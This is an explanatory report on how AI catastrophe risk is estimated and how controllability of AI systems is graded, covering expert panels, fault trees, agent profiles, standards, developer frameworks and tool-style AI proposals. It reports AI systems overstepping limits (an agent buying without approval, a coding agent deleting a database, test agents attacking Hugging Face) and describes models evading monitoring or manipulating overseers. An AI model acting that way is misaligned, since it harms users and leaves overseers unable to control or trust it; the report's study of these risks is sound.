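Later studies, like the 2022 survey, rank competition between AI developers among the worst dangers. They agree less about the other dangers, partly because their methods address different questions. Panel members may estimate only how likely a catastrophe is, while scenario writers may describe only how it would happen. Analysts who use fault trees try to do both by breaking a catastrophe into the events that would have to happen first and calculating its probability from the probabilities of those events.

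### The 2025 Delphi panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a **Delphi** study, in which experts answer the same questions several times. After each round, the organisers share the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts may revise their own answers. This way, experts can correct an answer if they misread a definition, and they can disagree with a famous colleague without doing so in public.

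The organisers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

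Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These are the averages for seven of them:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
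| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 5–10% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. The category "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as hacking and deception, whether a criminal exploits them or the system uses them unprompted. The two overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in both.

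The list has no entry for loss of control. Active loss of control, in which the system resists oversight, fits best under the entry for conflicting goals, and the passive kind falls under loss of human agency. Loss of human agency did not reach the top five, and neither did multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems or a failure that spreads from one system to the next. The experts put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe between 5 and 10 percent if mitigations are in place.

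That top five ranks risks by average severity, and a ranking by the chance of catastrophe would look different. The organisers calculate the average by numbering the severity levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability. Suppose a panel gives one risk a 10 percent chance of minor harm, 40 percent of substantial harm, 40 percent of severe harm and 10 percent of catastrophe, for an average of 3.5. Another risk might have 15, 20, 25, 20 and 20 percent on the five levels, for an average of 3.1. The second risk would rank lower even though it is twice as likely to end in catastrophe.

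Similarly, the experts thought conflicting goals were more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information, yet only false information made the top five. In their comments, some found it implausible that current kinds of AI would have goals of their own, while others thought this unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". The order within the top five means very little because the averages range only from 3.44 to 3.49.

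### What the percentages mean

These figures are closer to real probabilities than the 2022 plausibility ratings were, because an expert who adds five points to "catastrophic" has to take them from another level, and because the estimate covers what happens by a set date.

These estimates are still expert opinion. The organisers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly (800 million deaths, in one case), so the two sets of estimates may not conflict. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, calls such estimates best guesses made because evidence is lacking, and recommends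 that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that don't require a probability.

The figure for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6 to 7 percent with mitigations. That fits the 2022 respondents' apparent view that institutions can make the same technology much safer. But the organisers deliberately left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few company audits. They also didn't ask which measures would work.

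### Five scenarios with two endings each

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios against which policymakers can test their plans. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI takes over AI research and quickly improves into fully autonomous, general agents or levels off into narrower products, and in whether a single dominant actor develops the most advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. CFG chose them to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible, so the number of bad endings doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

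In the Plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest during 2026, and small, cheap models spread to phones and laptops. (In reality, investment has kept growing.) Early in 2027, the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on one enormous training run.

In the first ending, the run disappoints and AI stocks crash, but existing products keep improving everyday life. Doctors learn to cross-check the AI's advice, large companies strengthen their defences against cybercrime, and most people have time to adapt.

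In the second ending, the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival matches the result and publishes its model's trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model. A research collective breaks the model's protections against malicious retraining by December 2027. Criminals then use uncensored versions to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Governments eventually ban openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but they cannot recall the copies already online.

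Institutions had a chance to act in both endings. In the second, governments had months to intervene before the release, which was irreversible, but they saw no reason to restrict open models that were helping them run public services. This ending also drops the scenario's assumption that AI hits a ceiling, so it is more a warning to people who plan for a plateau than a description of one.

In Big AI, another of the gradual scenarios, a few companies control very useful agents that still need human oversight. In one ending, these companies become so powerful that even governments can't challenge them. Slow progress gives institutions time to respond, but they may not use it, or may lose the power to. They have less time in the fast scenarios, because CFG expects automated research to compress years of progress into months.

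### Calculating a catastrophe from its parts

CFG's stories show how one event leads to another but give no way to calculate the chance of the whole sequence. Fault trees, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants, allow that calculation. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies them to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human intelligence in most fields.

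The analyst starts with the catastrophe at the top of the tree and works down, asking what would have to happen for each event to occur. In Barrett and Baum's simplest tree, superintelligence must be physically possible, somebody must build it, it must become powerful enough to dominate the world, and it must act unsafely. An AND gate joins these four conditions because all of them are necessary. People might build superintelligence directly or build a lesser AI that improves itself, and an OR gate joins these two routes because either is enough.

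If two events are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the gates work as follows:

AND: *p* × *q*

OR: 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

The OR formula subtracts from 1 the chance that neither event happens.

Suppose the bicycle company wants to know the chance that a ruinous order placed by its purchasing agent will bankrupt it this year. The agent might place such an order because a fraudulent supplier tricks it (10 percent) or because it misreads its instructions (20 percent). For the company to pay for it, the spending cap would also have to fail (10 percent) and the manager would have to overlook the order (30 percent).

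Chance of a ruinous order: 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28

Chance of bankruptcy: 0.28 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0084

The risk is a little under 1 percent. Averaging the four probabilities, as Kilian and colleagues averaged their ratings, would give 17.5 percent, about twenty times as much. The average is also a poor guide for decisions. If the company abolished the spending cap, the risk calculated from the tree would rise tenfold, to 8.4 percent, but the average would rise only from 17.5 to 40 percent.

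A tree also identifies the smallest combinations of events that cause the disaster, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls minimal cut sets. The company has two, and both include a failed cap and an inattentive manager, along with either fraud or a misreading. A better cap protects against both combinations and a fraud detector against only one, which rating the four events separately could not show.

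### When one failure makes another likelier

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. Otherwise the second has to be the probability of that event *given* that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose the manager looks closely at an order only when the spending cap triggers a warning. If the cap fails, she gets no warning and might overlook the order 90 percent of the time instead of 30. The chance of bankruptcy is then 0.28 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 2.5 percent, three times the earlier figure. An agent trying to get the order through would raise the chance further, because it would look for a way past both safeguards.

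Barrett and Baum's fuller tree, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), contains links of this kind. Review boards could stop a dangerous project or require it to contain its AI. A secret project would escape both checks, so treating them as independent would underestimate the danger.

Institutions can also fail together. The Delphi experts gave AI developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing risk. The organisers point out that a developer under competitive pressure has reason both to neglect safety and to lobby for weaker regulation, which would undermine both safeguards at once.

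Dependence has the opposite effect on an OR gate. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. But if a single arms race drove most of them, they would tend to happen together or not at all, and the total could then be close to the highest individual figure, 21.5 percent. The Delphi organisers did not ask about the combined risk and warn against inferring that it is high.

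The structure of the tree may also be uncertain. Barrett and Baum don't know whether safety measures built in before an AI starts improving itself would be enough, or whether people would also need to intervene during the process. They mark such places with an "AND/OR?" gate. If each of two independent safeguards has a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 4 percent with an AND gate, where both have to fail, and 36 percent with an OR gate, where either failure is enough.

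A tree also covers only the disasters its authors include. Barrett and Baum's has no branch for criminals or armies that misuse AI. They also assume, for the sake of the model, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe, so gradual disempowerment would count only if it led to some further disaster. The 2016 tree has no probabilities because too many are unknown. That is a common limitation, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between policies.

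### Dates and unstated assumptions

The four futures described in 2022 also differ in when high-level AI arrives, from before about 2042 in Emergence to after about 2062 in Balancing Act.

Current forecasts are spread across that whole range. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with outstanding records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80 percent likely. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40 percent (half of 80), so the long wait in Balancing Act is quite plausible. By contrast, the prediction markets and computing models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed centre on the 2030s, within the period of Emergence.

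Much of the gap may come from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a market with an easier threshold will produce an earlier date. An early arrival would not make Emergence the most likely future, because that scenario also requires an arms race, a secret government programme and a sudden leap in ability.

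Expert opinion can also change a lot in a few years. The research group AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers about when they expect human-level AI. Their median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that several academic papers still relied on the 2061 figure.

Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to identify their assumptions. Most of the papers described AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Hardly any discussed what that growth would require, such as chips, electricity, investors and political support, or who would own the result. Many still gave precise probabilities. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make speculation look objective, and they call the futures in these papers "wishful worries" that policymakers should not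 prioritise.

The evidence supports the criticism of the papers better than the advice to policymakers. A paper that never mentions electricity has a gap in its argument, but electricity may still be available. The search terms also included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which made the reviewers likely to find papers about independent agents. The reviewers excluded books, blogs and think-tank reports, where much of this debate takes place. CFG, for example, does what the reviewers ask by starting each scenario with assumptions about things like data, computing power and funding, which readers can check as events unfold.

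### How independent is the agreement?

The 2022 respondents, the Delphi panel and CFG all regard competition and concentrated power as serious dangers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently, because they draw on the same body of writing. Kilian and colleagues recruited respondents partly on AI alignment forums. The Delphi organisers took their 24 risks from a database that combines 74 earlier classifications. Barrett and Baum built their trees from published work on superintelligence, much of it by Nick Bostrom. Experts read and sometimes write these works, and the Delphi panel also read one another's answers.

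Shared sources make a large panel less informative than it looks. If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average answer is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

About 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, and the organisers give a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for the chance that these capabilities cause a catastrophe. This interval assumes the experts' errors were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably much wider. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2 (a guess, since nobody has measured it), the 120 experts would provide about as much information as five independent experts, because 120 ÷ (1 + 119 × 0.2) is about 4.8.

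The experts disagreed sharply about the likelihood of a catastrophe from AI with conflicting goals, even though they knew the same arguments and had three rounds to persuade one another. Shared reading cannot so easily explain this disagreement.

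## Which properties make one AI system harder to control than another, and how are they graded?

Expert panels and fault trees estimate the danger from AI as a whole, but companies and regulators usually have to decide about one system at a time. Suppose a drug company uses three AI systems. A structure predictor calculates a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A chat assistant answers employees' questions. A coding agent repairs the company's software and has credentials that let it publish new code and change the live customer database.

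The predictor may outperform every scientist at the company, yet it is the easiest of the three systems to control. It runs only when given a sequence, returns a shape and stops. If its answers get worse, the company can ignore them. The coding agent changes the database directly, so ignoring it would not undo the changes it had already made.

### Capability and "Property X"

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) placed systems on two axes, capability and "Property X". Property X is a cluster of traits that includes acting like an agent, planning far ahead, and strategic awareness, meaning a grasp of who has power and how to influence events. They were most worried about systems high on both axes. They compared this to electricity, where climate damage depends on how much power a country generates and how much carbon each unit emits.

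Property X and capability can reinforce each other in an influence-seeking system, because more resources make it more capable and greater capability helps it find more resources. A structure predictor doesn't have this feedback loop, no matter how accurate it becomes.

Matteucci and colleagues themselves rated some well-known systems on Property X. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, got "none/low", despite leading the world at that task. ChatGPT got "low/medium", and CICERO, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, got "medium". The only "high" went to Gato, a DeepMind system that could play video games, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it was unexceptional at many of its tasks.

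Matteucci and colleagues conceded that Property X had no agreed definition or test, but expected experts to give similar ratings. Published ratings of self-driving cars make that doubtful. Matteucci and colleagues rated Tesla's driving software "none/low" because it plans only a short way ahead in a narrow field. Two years later, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, gave Waymo's driverless car 4 out of 5 for three of their four properties. The products differ, since Tesla's software needed an attentive driver, but much of the gap comes from what each team graded. Matteucci and colleagues deliberately excluded where a system operates, although a car's danger comes largely from being on a road.

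### Profiles of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They published four profiles:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

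AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go, but it scores lowest on efficacy and generality because it can do nothing else. The two language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old but still useful to compare, because much of the difference between them comes from tools, such as control of a web browser, which developers can add without retraining a model. The drug company's chat assistant would have a profile like ChatGPT-3.5's if it could only talk, and the company's coding agent would score at least as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

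The **autonomy** scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 1, a system automates a single task and people directly oversee the rest. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 4 it needs nobody under normal conditions. The structure predictor is at level 1, and an occasional review of its results is enough. The coding agent is at level 4 if it publishes its own repairs and alerts an engineer only when something looks wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest monitoring such agents continuously and having a way to override them.

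Autonomy reduces control almost by definition, because an agent saves labour only if people check it less often. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore consider level 5 autonomy, which has no oversight, undesirable unless the agent is contained, reliably aligned and limited in what it can do.

An agent's **efficacy** depends on how much it can change and where. One possible measure is empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 for how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. An agent that only watches would score near 0. But an agent with complete control over a toy world could score near 1, so the measure needs to be combined with a judgement about how much its environment matters.

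Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a grid to grade how much control an AI agent has over its environment. The rows range from observation to comprehensive control, and the columns are simulated environments, environments the agent can influence only through people, and physical environments. Slight control over physical objects scores 3, the same as moderate influence through people.

The coding agent doesn't fit any column well. When it deletes a customer record, it doesn't act through a person, but it doesn't move a physical object either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also hard to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it as acting mainly through people, though it can also send commands directly to other software. A regulator who used the grid as published might underrate agents that work only in software, even though software runs payrolls and manages hospital records.

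**Goal complexity.** A simple goal is easy to check. The company can compare a predicted protein shape with one measured in a laboratory, or an assistant's summary with one written by an employee. Checking is harder when an engineer tells the coding agent to make the website faster and the agent divides the job into dozens of smaller ones. One change might speed up the site by turning off detailed logging. Each change is defensible, but the company loses the record it used to check the agent's work. A reviewer would have to understand the whole plan to notice the problem.

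**Generality.** Developers of a specialised system know roughly what to test, though the system can still be dangerous. With a chat assistant, employees may ask about contracts, medical questions and tax advice within an hour, and some of these uses may be ones that nobody tested. If several departments depend on the same model, a failure can also affect all of them at once.

Opacity, the difficulty of seeing why a system does what it does, affects all four scales but is not one of them. The predictor, the assistant and the agent are all neural networks whose workings nobody can fully explain. This matters least for the predictor, because a laboratory can test a predicted shape without knowing how the software arrived at it. It matters most for the coding agent, because its plans are long and its mistakes may stay hidden for months. The agent's written reasoning may help reviewers, but only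 as far as it reflects what the agent is really doing.

### What the system can reach

Even with a careful profile of a system, the company cannot know at what point the system becomes uncontrollable. Stix and colleagues find no agreement on which capabilities would lead to loss of control, or at what level. Researchers even disagree about whether an AI would have to copy itself to pose the kind of danger they associate with self-spreading systems. Capabilities may also combine, so a system that is fairly good at both hacking and deceiving people could be more dangerous than one that excels at either, but thresholds for individual capabilities would miss it.

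They therefore recommend that policymakers concentrate on three things outside the system, which people can already change.

The first property is the system's deployment context, meaning what people use it for and where. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues consider a context high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

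Affordances are the opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as an e-mail account or the ability to run code. Permissions are what it may do with them. The coding agent's connection to the customer database is an affordance, and the company can let the agent read the records but not change them.

A limit on what an AI system may do is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask users before doing anything irreversible, such as buying something. One user told it to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking. The training had made the agent likely to ask, but nothing blocked the payment when it didn't. A payment card that required a code from the user would have blocked it. Similarly, giving an agent an account that cannot write to the database protects customer records better than telling it not to change them.

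Some permissions also let an agent gain others. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords may be able to rent more computers or extend its own access. The company therefore has to consider everything the agent could reach from its starting permissions, which may be much more than an administrator approved.

These choices can make a more capable system easier to control than a less capable one in the same field. Suppose the company replaces its coding agent with a much better one, but lets the new agent work only on a copy of the database and has an engineer publish its code. An older, clumsier agent with full credentials would be harder to stop and would do more damage before anyone noticed.

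The advantage may not last as systems improve. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems may persuade people to grant them more access or find ways around the restrictions. A read-only account that contains today's agent may not contain one that can find an unknown flaw in the database software. Capability therefore matters even when it does not determine the ranking, because it affects how well the protections work. Restrictions also make an agent less useful, so its owners will be tempted to relax them.

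### A standard for controllability

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, covers control itself instead of capability. It sets two conditions for a controllable system:

- The system can show its state to a controller, which may be a person or another machine.
- It can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

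Controllers act through **control points**, which may be switches, software functions or anything else that receives their signals. The coding agent's control points might include a pause button, a step at which engineers approve code, and a way to revoke its credentials. Its designers also have to plan how control passes from the agent to an engineer, and account for the problems this can cause. A pause button is of little use unless the agent has a safe point at which to pause. If an engineer stops the agent halfway through moving customer records, for example, some records may be in the old database, some in the new one and some in both.

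The specification classes uncertain states as unsafe, so an agent whose log has failed counts as unsafe even if it is working correctly, since nobody can confirm that it is.

Under the specification, a system is "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for or carry out feasible instructions. The listed causes include broken communications, defects, shortages of resources and security problems. This definition fits systems that break down better than those that resist control. An agent that receives an order to stop and could obey, but finds a way around it, does not clearly meet the definition. An agent that reports a false state might appear to satisfy the first condition.

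The ISO/IEC document measures the quality of a system's controls, not what the system can do or tends to do. The organisations that build or use the system can test it themselves. Because the document is guidance, a failed test has no legal consequence unless a law or contract adds one.

### The European risk class and code

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts a general-purpose model in a "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Crossing the threshold does not in itself bar a model from the market.

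Training computation is a rough proxy for capability that a developer can calculate before the model is finished. It doesn't measure what a system is permitted to do or how it behaves. If the drug company's chat assistant and coding agent run on the same model, that model has one classification, although the agent is much harder to control. The structure predictor is probably outside the class because it is not general-purpose.

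The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Loss of control is one of its four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code covers capabilities, such as deception and self-replication, and propensities (what a system tends to do), such as seeking power and resisting changes to its goals. Developers assess their own systems, although Uuk and colleagues found that the experimental evidence on such propensities is still weak.

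Stix and colleagues argue that the code's drafters probably did not mean loss of control to include cases like the coding AI that deleted a company's database, because the loss of one company's records would hardly count as a systemic risk. Under the code, such a risk must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

### How OpenAI grades loss of control

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public account of how it meets the European code and a similar Californian law. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. For loss of control it has three tiers:

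- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** It is broadly as good as an expert at long projects and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including checks on its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** It surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

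These tiers grade capability. A model that could evade detection but never does would be in a higher tier than a weaker model that often tries and fails. OpenAI's access controls don't affect the tier, but the company considers them later, when it judges how much risk remains after safeguards. If too much remains, it does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

The top tier is also hard to test for. If evaluators watch a model for a month and see no attempt to evade control, the model may have made none or hidden them all. OpenAI partly deals with this by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, and by treating a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. But the definition of tier 3 includes the inability to rule out evasion, so showing that a model belongs in a lower tier would require better tests. OpenAI describes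 the tiers as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

### Comparing the developers' lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules, which may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Developer | What the lines measure | Who judges | What follows |
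|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability, then whether safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group | At "High", no deployment until safeguards suffice; at "Critical", safeguards also during development |
| Anthropic | Capability, with a wider assessment in published Risk Reports | Anthropic, with provision for outside review | Stronger safeguards, but no automatic pause |
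| Google DeepMind | Capability, sometimes judged by its observed effects | Google DeepMind | Stronger security and a safety review before release |
| Meta | Whether a model would help someone carry out a specified catastrophe | Meta | At "High", no release; at "Critical", development stops |

Anthropic's entry would have been different in 2023, when its first policy was in force. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how that policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

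AI developers can measure similarly named capabilities differently. In 2025, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that does AI research. This capability matters for control because developers might hand over the work of building the next system to AI. Stix and colleagues report that Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". DeepMind's was that people had used the model to speed up AI development substantially compared with the past.

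A model that could replace a junior researcher, but whose developer has kept it away from research, has crossed Anthropic's threshold but not DeepMind's. Another model might be unable to replace anybody but make every researcher twice as productive, and it could cross only DeepMind's. So if two companies' models are both "below the threshold", readers can infer very little about which is easier to control.

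Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, where a person causes the catastrophe with the model's help. It had no separate category for a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone misusing it.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when a model approaches the top tier of the governance framework. A model reaches that tier for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

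On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. By August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of this type and was tightening network access and permissions in its research systems. OpenAI formally named Astra its first Critical model on September 1 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later.

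The release is consistent with the framework, which allows even a Critical model to be deployed if its safeguards are good enough. The grade determined how much protection Astra needed, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the safeguards provided that much.

A cyber threshold is relevant to control as well as misuse, because developers confine models with software. A model that can break into a well-defended network may also be able to escape that confinement.

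### When developers grade themselves

Each developer writes its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. It also stands to lose sales if it finds that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted several outside experts who thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. The article appeared 13 days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, so people outside the company had reached the more alarming conclusion first. The announcement does not prove them right, because they were discussing the models behind the attack and OpenAI was discussing an upcoming one.

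Vague wording leaves a developer more room to decide in its own favour. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, criticises the High cyber threshold because it depends on AI "automating" attacks, when AI could make human hackers far more dangerous well before it can automate their work. The post also says the framework is very unclear about how much assurance OpenAI would need before accepting its safeguards against misuse.

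Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued versions 3.0 through 3.3 of its policy between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework in August, just as Astra approached the highest level of the old one. Developers have good reasons to revise their rules as models and tests change, but revisions make it harder to compare this year's grades with last year's, or to tell whether a company has kept a promise.

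The developers mainly reply that they don't rely only on their own opinion. OpenAI has outside experts try to make its models misbehave, and commissions evaluations from third parties. Anthropic's policy has rules for choosing outside reviewers, giving them access and deciding what their reviews contain. OpenAI can also point to its rule of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear. The Astra decision reasonably supports this, since it brought the company restrictions and bad publicity.

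These replies are more convincing against a charge of carelessness than against one of conflicting interests, because outsiders can contribute evidence and criticism but the developer still decides whether to go ahead. Published thresholds make that decision easier to challenge. The experts who spoke to Fortune could accuse OpenAI of crossing its own threshold because OpenAI had published it. To settle the accusation, they would also have needed the test results and access to the models.

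## Are tools easier to control than autonomous agents?

Developers would have fewer hard judgements about safeguards if they built systems easier to control from the start. Several researchers have proposed AI that answers questions or does limited jobs instead of pursuing goals in the world. Such systems seem easier to control, as long as people keep using them that way. The main doubts are whether they can compete with agents and how easily someone could turn one into an agent.

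### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes four kinds of very capable AI:

- An **oracle** only answers questions.
- A **genie** carries out a command, then waits for the next one.
- A **sovereign** pursues broad, long-range goals without waiting for commands.
- A **tool** is software that does not pursue goals at all, like a much better route planner.

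An oracle asked about malaria would describe a treatment. A genie would produce and distribute the treatment, then stop. A sovereign instructed to improve human health might decide for itself to tackle malaria first.

An oracle can affect the world only through its answers, so its developers can cut it off from networks and machinery to prevent it from escaping or acting directly against people. Isolation works less well for a genie, which has to act to be useful, but its operators can ask for a preview of its actions and make it work in stages. A sovereign has neither safeguard, so its developers would have to get its goals right the first time. Even an isolated oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers, for example by steering them towards questions that are easy to answer.

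Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's scheme, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the agent carries out the action while the tool only explains it. Because such a tool doesn't have the goal of getting the car anywhere, it has no incentive to deceive the driver.

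Bostrom was less confident, because a powerful search can find solutions its designers never considered. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, but the search produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. That result was harmless, but a search for the best business plan might find one that depends on deceiving regulators. If the tool displays the plan, people can reject it, provided they understand it.

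### Many services instead of one mind

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that AI could become generally capable without any single system having general goals. In its Comprehensive AI Services model, people would draw on a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Agents could still exist, but as products for particular jobs.

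Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translation system might need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology. But each job starts with a text and ends with its translation, and the system gains nothing by planning beyond that job. Optimising for speed as well as quality also discourages it from using computation on anything else.

The translator has no open-ended goal and no way to improve itself. A separate development process produces each new version, which people can test before release. This prevents a single agent from repeatedly rewriting itself and using its growing abilities to pursue its own ends.

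Drexler also proposes a way to keep advice from becoming manipulation. Suppose a service advises hospitals on how to reduce infections. If its developers reward it whenever infections fall after it gives advice, it can improve its score by becoming more persuasive, since advice that a hospital ignores has no effect. They could instead reward it for correctly predicting what would happen *if* the hospital took a given step. Becoming more persuasive would then not improve its score, and it could list the options with their costs and risks.

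Drexler acknowledges that the model has limits. Competition may still favour systems that give appealing but bad advice, and criminals could use the services or build dangerous agents with them. Preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among many connected services also needs more study.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to be dangerous in the way a rogue agent is, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities. They restrict both goals and affordances because agency comes in degrees and either restriction might be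 incomplete.

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory given the data)

Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well. One implies that the drug is harmless, and the other implies that it will damage the liver in 40 percent of patients. The system should report a 20 percent risk of liver damage. A neural network with ordinary training might learn only the first theory and report no risk.

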